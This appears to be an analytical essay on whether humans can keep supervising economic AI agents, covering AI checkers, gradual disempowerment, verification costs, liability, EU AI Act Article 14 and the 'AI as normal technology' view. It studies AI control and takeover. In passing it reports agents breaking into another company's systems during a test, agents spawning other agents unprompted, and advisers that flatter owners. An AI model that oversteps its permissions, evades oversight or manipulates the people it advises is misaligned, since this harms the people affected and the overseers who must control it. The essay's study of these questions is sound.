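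People have to decide what the checkers enforce. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, argues that people should judge a project's few decisions and rules and let machines check every change against them. People cannot keep reading every change as output grows. Staff who can review 120 orders a day can check all of them when there are 120, a tenth when there are 1,200 and 1% when there are 12,000, but the number of rules need not grow as fast. Gholinejad reports no measured benefit from the method, and he warns that written rules go out of date. A checker that still has last year's list of approved suppliers will keep enforcing it after the list changes.

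People also have to audit the checkers against cases whose right answers they know. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared errors. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can reduce the number of trusted examples needed by more than half. To measure a miss rate of about 10% to within 3 percentage points, an auditor needs roughly 380 dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, she would have to examine about 380,000 actions to find that many, so in practice she would plant most of the dangerous ones. She would also have to repeat the audit whenever the company changed the model.

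Finally, people have to decide the cases that the AI checkers can't. These will tend to be the hardest cases, and the people deciding them may have lost some of their skill because they no longer handle the easy ones.

Using AI systems as supervisors moves the limit on human supervision but doesn't remove it. Rules, audits and difficult cases still take human time, and a growing economy of agents will need more of each. But if this human work grows with the number of new kinds of decision instead of the number of actions, people could keep up with far more agents, and with faster ones.

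Better planning raises a different problem, because a person who can't foresee how a planner will satisfy a rule can't easily write a good one. Difficult cases also remain difficult for her to judge when an AI system refers them to her. Debate could help with such cases, but the people in Carro and colleagues' experiment still chose wrongly 42% of the time after reading a debate. An audit also needs someone who knows the right answers, and where no person does, the auditors will have to get them from another AI system.

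## The argument that unsupervised agents will come to direct the economy

People could lose the direction of the economy without any AI system trying to take it from them. Each firm would only have to keep making a choice that looks sensible at the time, which is to let its agents act without waiting for a person. The argument that this will happen has five steps:

1. AI agents become cheap and numerous.
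2. People who can supervise them stay scarce.
3. Competition rewards firms that supervise less.
4. Decisions about what to make, buy and build therefore pass to agents.
5. People lose the means to take those decisions back.

Few writers defend the whole argument. Carl Shulman's case for a huge population of AI workers supports only the claim that there will be many agents. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models how agents could get cheaper while supervision stays scarce, and why firms would then skip supervision. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition would shift decisions to AI systems and that people might be unable to take those decisions back. It cites Christiano's 2019 scenario for the claim that AI labour will be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee.

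A long argument can be much less likely to be true than any one of its steps. If each of the five steps here had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%.

The claim that agents will become cheap and numerous is well supported, but the support is stronger for some kinds of work than for others. Catalini and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and by less than 0.53% once he allowed for tasks that depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success. His estimate predates most of today's agents. But if he is right about such tasks, billions of agents could do easily measured work while people still make the most important decisions.

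### Cheap agents and expensive checks

In the model of Catalini and colleagues, every task in the economy has a position i between 0 and 1, with the hardest to automate at 1. Each task has two costs:

cost to automate = i / computing power

cost to verify = wage × feedback time / experience

The wage is what an expert checker earns, and feedback time is how long a mistake takes to become apparent. A compiler reports a coding error in milliseconds, but a bad investment may look fine for years, and whoever approved it is responsible for it all that time. Experience lowers the cost of checking because it often lets the checker predict the outcome instead of waiting for it.

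A firm automates a task if the agent costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to verify the task if the check costs less than its verification budget, which is the most it will pay for safety. These two conditions divide work into four zones. The last column gives examples from an imaginary shop.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | Reordering milk |
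| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | Choosing suppliers for the next five years |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | Repairing a freezer |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | Judging whether to trust a business partner |

Suppose the shop has ten equally important tasks. Agents can do eight of them cheaply, and the shopkeeper can afford to check five, including four of those eight. The "measurability gap" is the difference between the share of tasks agents can do cheaply and the share people can afford to check, here 80% − 50% = 30 percentage points. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that meet both conditions, here 40% of all tasks, or half of what the agents do. The gap slightly understates the problem, because four tasks, not three, are cheap to automate and too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the risk comes from these unchecked tasks.

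In the model, the cost to automate falls towards zero as computing power grows, so agents can eventually do every task cheaply. The cost to verify doesn't fall with it, so the verifiable share can never exceed what people can afford to check. The derivation is correct, but it takes only a line or two because it follows from the model's assumption that computing power lowers one cost and not the other. Tools that help people see what agents are doing can shorten feedback time, but in the model they are a separate investment that society may or may not make.

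The argument depends even more on another assumption in the model, that unverified agents add nothing to useful output even if they do the job well. If 1,000 agents are working and half of what they do is verifiable, only the output of 500 counts. Catalini and colleagues have in mind work that passes every test and fails later, which they call "counterfeit utility". An example is a hedge fund's steady profits that depend on a hidden risk. Such work exists, but some unchecked work is fine. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, quality did not visibly suffer as human review declined, so most of the unreviewed code presumably did its job.

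### The loss of junior posts

The checkers' experience can also shrink. People in the model gain experience by doing the work themselves or by deliberate practice, for instance on a simulator, and they lose some of it every year:

yearly change in experience = hands-on work + practice − decay rate × experience

Suppose people spend half their time on hands-on work, don't otherwise practise, and lose 10% of their experience a year. Their experience settles at 0.5/0.1 = 5 units. If agents take over most of the work and people spend only a tenth of their time on it, their experience slowly falls towards 1 unit. A check that used to cost $15 would then cost about $30 after ten years and eventually $75, if wages and everything else stayed the same.

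Catalini and colleagues describe a "Missing Junior Loop", in which firms automate the routine jobs where beginners used to learn, and later find that nobody has learnt enough to check the agents. The remaining experts also help to automate their own work, because every correction they make can become training data for the next model. Simulators could replace some of the lost practice, but a simulator that reproduced a task perfectly would also make the task easy to automate.

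In the equation, people learn nothing from time spent checking. That can't be quite right, though a junior buyer who reviews an agent's orders all day probably learns less than she would by doing the buying.

There is some evidence that this process has begun. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where AI mostly replaced work instead of assisting with it. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the relative decline at 19%. A shortage of senior checkers would take much longer to appear, and these figures can't show whether one is coming.

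The paper is theoretical. It explains how the measurability gap could widen, but gives no estimates of the gap's current size or growth rate, the cost to verify, or the verifiable share.

The best objection to the claim that supervision will stay scarce is that machines could do the checking. Catalini and colleagues allow for AI checkers, whose cost falls as computing power grows, but assume, without measuring the effect, that AI checking is far more dangerous than it looks because the checkers share errors with the agents. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that, because of shared errors, a second AI checker helps less than one would hope, but still helps. Anthropic's automated check did far better than its human testers. AI checkers may well keep verification cheap and prevent many bad decisions, but humans still wouldn't control the decisions.

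### What a firm gains by not checking

Suppose a task is worth $20. An agent can do it for $1, and a person can review the result for $15. One result in 100 is faulty and causes $2,000 of damage, an average of $20 per task. The firm pays only $200 of each $2,000, and other people bear the rest.

If review catches every failure before it does damage, the firm gains $4 per task (20 − 1 − 15). If the firm skips review, it gains $17 (20 − 1 − 2), but society loses $1 (20 − 1 − 20). The table gives the average result per task and assumes that fixing a caught failure costs nothing.

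| | Firm's gain if it pays $200 per failure | Firm's gain if it pays all $2,000 | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $17 | −$1 | −$1 |
| Perfect review | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| Review that catches 13.6% of failures | $2.27 | −$13.28 | −$13.28 |

Full liability makes perfect review worthwhile, because the firm now loses $1 without it and gains $4 with it. But if reviewers catch only 13.6% of failures, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the firm loses about $13 on the task with review. It would lose less by skipping review, and would do best not to use the agent for this task.

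In general, review pays for the firm only if

chance of failure × share caught × damage the firm pays for > cost of review

Even if reviewers catch every failure, the firm will supervise its agents only if it is liable for more than $1,500 of the $2,000. If it is liable for the full amount, its reviewers still have to catch more than 75% of failures. A legislator who wants firms to supervise their agents therefore needs strict rules, which a law can supply, and good reviewers, which it can't.

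Suppose the firm could instead use an automated check that costs 50 cents and catches 89% of failures, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's check blocked. Under full liability, the firm would gain $20 − $1 − $0.50 − $2.20 = $16.30. An automated check might do far worse on ordinary business mistakes, but a firm that could get a similar result would not pay $15 for a person. Liability gives firms a reason to prevent damage in the cheapest way, which may not be human supervision.

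Competition makes it harder for a firm to keep reviewing its agents' work. With limited liability, a firm that skips review has costs of $3 per task, including its share of the damage, while a firm that reviews has costs of $16. If the first firm cuts its price to $10, the second can't match it without losing money. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen across the economy as AI systems get better at choosing investments and suppliers, until firms that keep strict human oversight can no longer compete. Catalini and colleagues add that one firm's checking produces tools and knowledge that help its rivals, so even a firm facing moderate liability will tend to check less than would be best for everyone.

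The record so far is mixed. Some firms, including Anthropic and He and colleagues' company, have cut back on human review, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra despite strong competitors. Firms sometimes give up an advantage when the danger is obvious and they expect to be blamed, but the possible damage from most agent decisions is smaller and harder to trace.

Governments face similar pressure. If each of two countries cares mainly about its lead over the other, neither will slow down alone to make its AI systems safer, even if each would prefer that both slow down. Catalini and colleagues treat this as a prisoner's dilemma. The argument is weaker if leaders also fear what their own systems might do, because slowing down then has a benefit whatever the rival does.

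### From doing the work to directing the economy

A shopkeeper who lets an agent reorder milk still decides whether to run a shop. The argument holds only if agents take over larger decisions too, which may happen gradually. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If the assistants shape what the teams produce, and those teams outcompete people working alone, important work could drift away from what people value even while a person still approves all of it.

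Kulveit and colleagues observe that the economy serves people partly because it depends on their work and spending. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas wanted to earn money, and she can pay for it because somebody wanted her work too. If AI does most of the work, wages no longer supply most people with money to spend. Strikes lose their force because employers can replace strikers with software, and boycotts lose theirs as consumers buy a smaller share of what firms sell.

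Firms also have reasons to switch to AI that are unrelated to the quality of its work. An employer pays payroll taxes and follows safety rules for human staff but not for software. People who expect AI to take over an occupation stop training for it, so firms need AI to do the work those people would have done. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment", and it could begin before AI is good at the job.

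In this argument, disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose that people's spending makes up 99% of economic activity and grows by 3% a year, while activity that AI systems direct for their own purposes makes up 1% and grows by 30% a year. After 20 years, the AI systems would direct more than half of the economy, even though people would be spending about 80% more than before and there would have been no recession. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems also outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities. Both outcomes are possibilities rather than forecasts, and the growth rates in the example are invented.

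The same argument applies to the state. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff the offices and serve in the police and army, which gives citizens some power even in a dictatorship. Officials can apply a bad law gently, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated army might not refuse. If AI systems also draft and interpret the laws, citizens may need another AI system to understand their own rights. People might still vote, but for politicians who depend on AI systems for advice about what is possible.

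Kulveit and colleagues use "rentier states" to show what happens when a government needs its people less. These states live on revenue from resources such as oil, so they can ignore their citizens more easily than states that depend on taxing them. Profits from AI could have the same effect. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one after oil made it rich, so the institutions a country has when the money arrives probably matter a lot.

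### Why obedient agents might not prevent it

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting an AI to do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues claim that aligning each AI with its owner would not be enough, because the system as a whole can drift from what people want even while every AI in it follows its instructions.

Suppose a town has 20 shops, and each owner has an AI agent. Each agent advises its owner to replace her staff with AI, and the advice is correct, because a shop that keeps its staff will have higher prices than those that don't. But each shop's staff were also customers of the other shops, so when every owner follows the advice, the town becomes poorer. None of the owners wanted this, even though every agent served its owner faithfully.

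A strong reply is that if people own the firms and the agents do what the owners want, people still direct the economy, even if only a few of them do. That would be a serious concentration of human power, but it isn't control by AI. The agents might also solve the town's problem. An agent that served its owner would warn her where this was heading, and 20 agents could agree much faster than 20 shopkeepers could to keep some of the staff.

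Kulveit and colleagues accept that power may become concentrated among a few people, but think that much of it could also pass to AI systems. Markets could become too fast for human owners to take part in and too complicated for them to understand. Some AI systems might in effect own themselves. How far this answers the objection depends on how much better the agents plan than their owners. An owner who can't judge her agent's plans has only nominal control, but she can still refuse to sell the shop. If the agents are aligned in a demanding sense, which includes telling owners what they would want to know, it is hard to see why the owners would all be surprised. Their claim is most convincing for agents that carry out instructions well and do nothing more.

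### Whether people could take the decisions back

Handing decisions to AI is much less worrying if people can reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must lose meaningful influence, and they must permanently lose every realistic means of restoring it. An economy in which agents make nearly all the decisions would not meet the second condition if people could still change the rules and had other ways to get the work done.

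People can lose those means by forgetting how to use them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that come to see human deliberation as a delay and remove it. In this account, people then get less practice at contesting decisions, and eventually nobody is able to.

Remedies can also create new dependence. A government could tax the profits from AI and pay everyone an income to make up for lost wages. But people would then depend on the state for their income, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. They give similar examples for culture, and conclude that people's economic, political and cultural influence could all decline together, as losses in one area make influence in the others harder to defend.

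Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that such scenarios leave out how people would react. He examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and objects that the feedback in both only makes things worse, whereas in reality people who lose their jobs or influence organise, vote and sometimes riot. These reactions affect which technologies spread and how. He considers both scenarios technologically determinist, meaning that they assume technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people can decide not to walk through.

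*Gradual Disempowerment*, published 19 months before this criticism, anticipates part of it. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether humans would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and answer "not necessarily", because companies that gain from AI will use their money to influence politics and public opinion. They also give a deeper answer to appeals to history, which is that strikes, protests and revolutions worked because employers and rulers needed the people who took part. If AI removes that need, past resistance is a poor guide to whether future resistance would succeed.

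Timing therefore matters a great deal, because people have the most power to resist while firms and states still need them, which is also when the losses are smallest and easiest to ignore. Jedlička expects serious conflict to start early, because people react to what they think is coming as well as to what has happened. If he is right, a smooth and unopposed decline is unlikely. But early conflict could end in many ways, and his own list of social mechanisms includes lock-in, by which a society gets stuck with an arrangement it would no longer choose. He makes a good case that more outcomes are possible than the scenarios suggest, but a weaker case that they would restore human control.

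Recent events give some support to both sides. California is suing OpenAI over the safeguards for its model tests, which is the kind of resistance Jedlička has in mind. The European Union has postponed its main rules on high-risk AI.

### Customers

Customers could force firms to supervise their agents even if the law didn't. In the example of the $20 task, suppose the $1,800 of damage per failure that the firm doesn't pay for falls on the customer. If she knows that a firm skips review, its work is worth $18 less to her on average, so she will pay only $2. The firm then loses $1 per task by skipping review, the same as it would under full liability.

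This works only if she can tell which firms review. Suppose that half of them do and she can't tell which, so she pays $11 to either kind. The firms that review lose $5 per task, and the others make $8. As the careful firms leave the market, customers learn to expect careless work and the price falls to $2, at which even the careless firms lose money.

The economist George Akerlof described this problem of hidden quality in 1970, using the market for used cars. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) applies it to AI. If agents can produce convincing proof that fraudulent goods are genuine, real and fake goods sell at the same price, and honest sellers can't charge more for their honesty. Catalini and colleagues hope that tamper-proof records of how agents did their work will let careful firms charge more. Such records would help customers judge firms, though a record that a reviewer clicked "approve"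 doesn't show that she read what she approved.

Customers also have little reason to pay for review when others suffer the damage. For example, if a firm's agents break into another company's computers, the firm's customers may still be satisfied.

### Liability and insurance

Courts have started to hold firms responsible for what their AI systems do. Blycha and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal that in 2024 rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That year, an American court refused to dismiss a claim that the software company Workday had acted as an employer's agent when its AI screened job applicants. Blycha and colleagues also argue that a firm can't excuse itself by saying that its agent was unpredictable. Liability generally depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, and enough agents have exceeded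 their instructions that any firm should expect it.

It is still an open question whether firms should face strict liability, which means paying for the damage even if they took reasonable care. Under the ordinary rule of negligence, a victim has to show that the firm was careless, which can be difficult when several companies supplied parts of the agent and it acted within seconds. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but somebody still has to trace the damage to a particular firm. Blycha and colleagues have an interest in stressing this difficulty, because they are proposing a registry to solve it.

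Even full liability can fail to deter a firm that can't pay. A firm with $50,000 in the bank has little reason to care whether its agents cause $1 million or $10 million of damage. Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would have to pay and would want to know how the firm supervises its agents. For the $20 task with no review, an insurer that covered all the damage would have to charge at least $20, which would leave the firm with a loss. If the firm could show that its checks caught nine in ten failures, the fair premium would fall to $2.

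Catalini and colleagues expect firms to compete by guaranteeing their agents' work, and to have experts check enough of it to keep the guarantees affordable. That would give human checkers a secure place in the economy, though perhaps only at a few large companies with enough money to cover the losses when guaranteed work fails.

Insurers also face the risk that copies of one model will all fail on the same day. If 1,000 agents each failed at one such task, the insurer would owe $2 million at once, so it would need far larger reserves than if they failed independently. Insurers also need records of past failures to set prices, but agents change every few months. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability without practical insurance could stop firms from using agents. That might be a good result for the most dangerous uses.

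*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents hold assets and answer for harm through "A-corps", companies with human owners. This would give victims somebody to sue. It would also give agents a recognised place in the economy, and the paper considers the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. It replies that the returns from automation have to flow somewhere, and that other kinds of disempowerment need political remedies. This is a reasonable defence of the proposal, but it leaves the problem of political power unsolved.

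### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Legislators can also require human oversight directly, even where a machine would be cheaper. The best-known attempt is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong;
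- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

Oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together these articles cover most of what a supervisor needs for effective control, but they generally don't require a person to approve each action. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

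These duties do not apply yet. The first were due in August 2026, but Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, they will still miss many agents. An agent that screens job applicants is normally high-risk, but one that buys stock for a shop is not, however much money it spends. The Act was written to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, not to keep people in charge of purchasing. Gardhouse and colleagues also think that its oversight rules suit agents badly, because firms buy agents to work without people. The Act is designed for systems whose risks are fairly stable and can be described by the supplier before anyone uses them,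 whereas an agent's risks depend on which tools and tasks its owner gives it next.

Article 14 could still affect systems it doesn't cover, since a supplier that has built a good way to interrupt its hiring agent may put the same controls into its purchasing agent. But a company could comply fully with Article 14 and leave its buying, pricing and investment to agents that nobody watches.

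## The view that AI stays a tool under human direction

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in charge of AI even as it becomes far more capable. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. "Normal" is slightly misleading, because they compare AI to electricity. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, and call it "a tool that we can and should remain in control of".

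Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is partly a description of present AI, partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. They offer the prediction as the median outcome, without giving probabilities, and leave out military AI. Their argument depends on AI capability turning into economic power slowly and on firms finding that badly controlled AI is unprofitable, not on agents staying scarce or weak.

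### From a better model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between advances in AI methods, such as a better language model, the applications developers build with them, and the adoption of those applications. Suppose a model released on Monday could do all of the shopkeeper's buying. Somebody would still have to connect it to her stock records, and one of her wholesalers takes orders only by phone. She would also have to learn when to trust it. A better model released the next day would shorten few of these delays.

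Their historical example is electric power. Factory owners gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because they first had to redesign whole factories around production lines and change how they hired and trained people.

Where mistakes can do serious harm, safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been predicting sepsis from the treatment for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of statistical prediction for decisions about people, in areas such as child welfare and criminal risk, and found that most still relied on decades-old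 methods.

Some of the essay's figures are out of date. It reports that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Claude Code users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with it. Programming is a favourable case because the work is already on a computer and most mistakes are easy to undo. But it shows that the delay in adoption can be short where those conditions hold, and much office work nearly meets them.

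### Intelligence and power

People who fear losing control of AI usually expect growing capability to give AI systems power, and power that nobody can check to lead to a loss of control. Many of them accept that capability will bring power, and try to prevent the loss of control by making powerful systems' goals match people's. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep capable systems from gaining that power. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and a system has only as much of it as people and institutions allow. For example, an agent with a $500 card can spend no more than $500, however well it plans its purchases.

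They also deny that AI can be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people using it. They argue that humans are powerful because of their tools, and that AI is another tool.

This comparison is limited because a human-AI team can always match the AI alone by copying its every answer, even if the human contributes nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this has happened in chess, where a person can hardly do better than defer to the program. They think few real tasks are like chess, because speed of calculation seldom matters as much. Where it does, as in running a nuclear reactor, they say engineers build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts and people keep control of the rest.

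They support this view with two predictions that could prove wrong. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The second is that it will not meaningfully outperform them at persuading people to act against their own interests. The first prediction avoids the problem of people just copying a better forecaster, because they have only simple tools.

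Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, objected that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is little reason to think they are near the limit of forecasting ability. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant a biological limit. People forecast better with better polls and training, and Narayanan and Kapoor think simple tools then achieve nearly all the accuracy the available data allow. That may be true of elections, where chance plays a large part, but it is less obviously true of planning a supply chain, where there is far more to calculate.

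The persuasion prediction is harder to test. The essay discounts an experiment in which AI talked people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give willingly. By that standard, even an AI system that raised far more money than professional fundraisers would not disprove the prediction.

### Control without approving every action

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect people to approve what agents do one action at a time. They think that in most settings this either turns the person into a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor, which is close to what the experiments on approval prompts suggest. They propose methods from computer security and safety engineering instead. Applied to the shopkeeper's agent, some of these would look like this:

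| Method | In the shop | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (only the access a job requires) | The agent can order stock but can't borrow money or raise its own limit | Decide what the job requires |
| Circuit breaker | Ordering stops when a day's total reaches $500 | Choose the figure and decide when to restart |
| Fail-safe | If the agent breaks down, the shop repeats last week's order | Keep the standard order up to date |
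| Reversible actions | Every order stays open to cancellation for a day | Look at the orders within the day |
| Periodic audit | Somebody compares a month of orders with what the shop needed | Know what the shop needed |

The first three take very little of her time, and they work even on an agent that plans better than she does, because she can set a spending limit without understanding the agent's spending decisions. This is the strongest argument for continued control.

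But a limit mostly determines what an agent may not do. If the shopkeeper has 20 shops, each with an agent that may spend $500 a day, the agents can spend $3.65 million a year without breaking a rule, and they choose what to buy. Unless someone checks the orders in time to cancel them, these agents are autonomous, however well the limits work. Narayanan and Kapoor would call this human control because people set the terms and can end the arrangement. Both descriptions are accurate, and some of the disagreement about whether people will "stay in control" is about which one matters.

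The essay also predicts that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, including specifying what it should do, much as factory workers moved from making things by hand to running the machines that make them. This shift would greatly increase oversight capacity. If 100 employees work 40 hours a week and spend 5% of that time overseeing agents, they supply 200 hours of oversight a week. At 80%, they would supply 3,200 hours, 16 times as much. But this gain happens only once. If the agents' output doubled every year and each piece needed as much checking as before, the extra hours would be enough for four years. After that, the firm would need better methods of control as well as more people overseeing the agents.

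Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to drive most of this change, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. They answer the worry that competition rewards firms for supervising less by arguing that firms cutting safety to compete is an old problem, which regulators have dealt with in mines, meatpacking and aviation by making companies bear the cost of poor safety. They also believe safety helps explain why Waymo, which was cautious, leads the self-driving car market, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which were more reckless, failed.

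Four companies (the fourth is Tesla) are a small sample, and cars are a favorable case for this argument because crashes are public, police and journalists investigate them, and a regulator can take away a company's licence. An AI purchasing agent could slowly tie a business to the wrong suppliers without any single event that would prompt an investigation.

### What they changed their minds about

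In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also restated their central claim that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it rather than when they develop it, so society has many chances to intervene.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, before the model mainly responsible had been released. This incident is awkward for the view's central claim. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), published two months later, the view's proponents say they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how fast agents would improve at hacking because they had given too little weight to how unevenly AI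 abilities develop.

They still think the incident supports their approach. They think known control methods, which OpenAI didn't use, would have prevented it. They add that the agents' behaviour became public while such agents were still far from doing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, as one would expect if dangers grow gradually and with warning. They now say that control remains unsolved and will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in it. They want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and to set standards for how those companies govern themselves.

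This candid revision weakens the original view more than they acknowledge. The 2025 essay predicted that market forces would lead firms to control their AI. OpenAI had expert staff, plenty of money, a reputation to protect, and access to the necessary methods. If it still didn't use them, the main obstacle may be getting firms to use good controls, which the essay had treated as the easier part. On the other hand, a company that can prevent an incident with known methods is in a much better position than one that can't, and firms do sometimes learn from public embarrassment.

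### Planning as a service

Narayanan and Kapoor say little about how a person might use an AI that plans much better than she does. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, had already described one way in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that advanced AI would more naturally take the form of many services, each of which does a task and delivers a result, than of one independent mind. He called this "comprehensive AI services". Developers would still build agents for particular jobs, but agents would be one kind of product among many.

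His clearest example is translation, which shows that vast knowledge doesn't by itself make a system pursue goals in the world. A translation system might need to know more than any human about law, chemistry and history to get every sentence right, but it would still only take in a text, produce a translation and stop.

The same idea can apply to planning. Suppose the shopkeeper wants to open a second shop. One service forecasts demand in each part of town, and another uses the forecasts to draw up ten plans. A third estimates what each plan would cost and how it might fail, and a fourth, from a different supplier, checks the plans for harm to other people. She chooses a plan, and further services negotiate the lease or order the shelves. Together the services may plan far better than any person could, but only the shopkeeper pursues the whole project. None of the services has the continuing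 goal of making the business grow, keeps the company's money, or carries on after its task is done.

An adviser could still manipulate her to get its way. Drexler argues that this depends on what developers train the adviser to do. Suppose a plan would earn $10,000 if she adopted it, and she would adopt it 40% of the time after an honest description and 90% of the time after a flattering one.

| What developers reward | Honest description | Flattering description |
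|---|---|---|
| Average profit over all the advice given | $4,000 | $9,000 |
| Average profit when she follows the advice | $10,000 | $10,000 |

An adviser trained on the first measure gains by flattering her, but one trained on the second does not, because it gets no credit for being persuasive. However, a company that sells advice has a reason to prefer the first measure, since customers keep paying for advice they like. Drexler acknowledges that competition might favour systems with perversely appealing messages.

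Drexler also thought that competition would give firms little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. He argued that speed matters most in small, tactical actions, while quality matters more than speed in strategy. An AI good enough to make excellent strategic decisions could also suggest excellent options to decision-makers. He expected senior people to keep the final choice because they usually like having authority.

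The weak point is coordination, meaning the decisions about which services to call and how to combine their results. Drexler treats this as a service too. But if one AI system forecasts, plans, hires the other services and keeps going until the second shop makes money, the whole may behave much like an independent planner even if each part is bounded. He wrote that the conditions for avoiding this needed further study, and the need is greater now that coding agents divide up jobs and start other agents without being told to.

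### Tools and agents

This disagreement dates back to at least 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a research institute for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, he suggested building "tool AI" instead. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. A tool AI would calculate which action best met some goal and show the answer and the reasons for it, but a person would decide whether to act.

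Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in 2016 with *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that even if people could build such tools, agents would outperform them, so people would stop using the tools. An agent doesn't have to wait for a human to read its advice. It can also learn better, because it can choose which experiments to run, which data to collect and how to use its computing time.

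How much a firm loses by waiting depends on the decision. If a system does its part in one stretch of time and a person then needs another to decide, the work takes longer by a factor of

(working time + deciding time) / working time

An agent might prepare a milk order in 10 seconds, and the shopkeeper might take 3 minutes to approve it. Her approval makes the job take 190/10 = 19 times as long. If planning and opening a new shop takes 90 days and she spends one more day deciding, the delay is only about 1%. Gwern's first argument is therefore very strong for milk orders and very weak for new shops, and Drexler made roughly the same distinction.

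Events since 2025 mostly support Gwern's argument about small actions. Many programmers who could have kept copying code from chatbots moved to agents that edit the files themselves, and a lot of them then turned off the approval prompts. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of a coding agent has more than doubled since late 2025. His second argument has also held up fairly well, because developers now train models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success.

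People may still be making the larger decisions. An agent can replace the person who typed the code while someone else decides what the program is for. There is now some evidence on whether people use agents this way.

### Who decides in coding sessions

Anthropic examined about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session, classify them as planning or execution, and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write.

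On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In a typical session, the user wrote about four prompts, and Claude took around ten actions in response to each.

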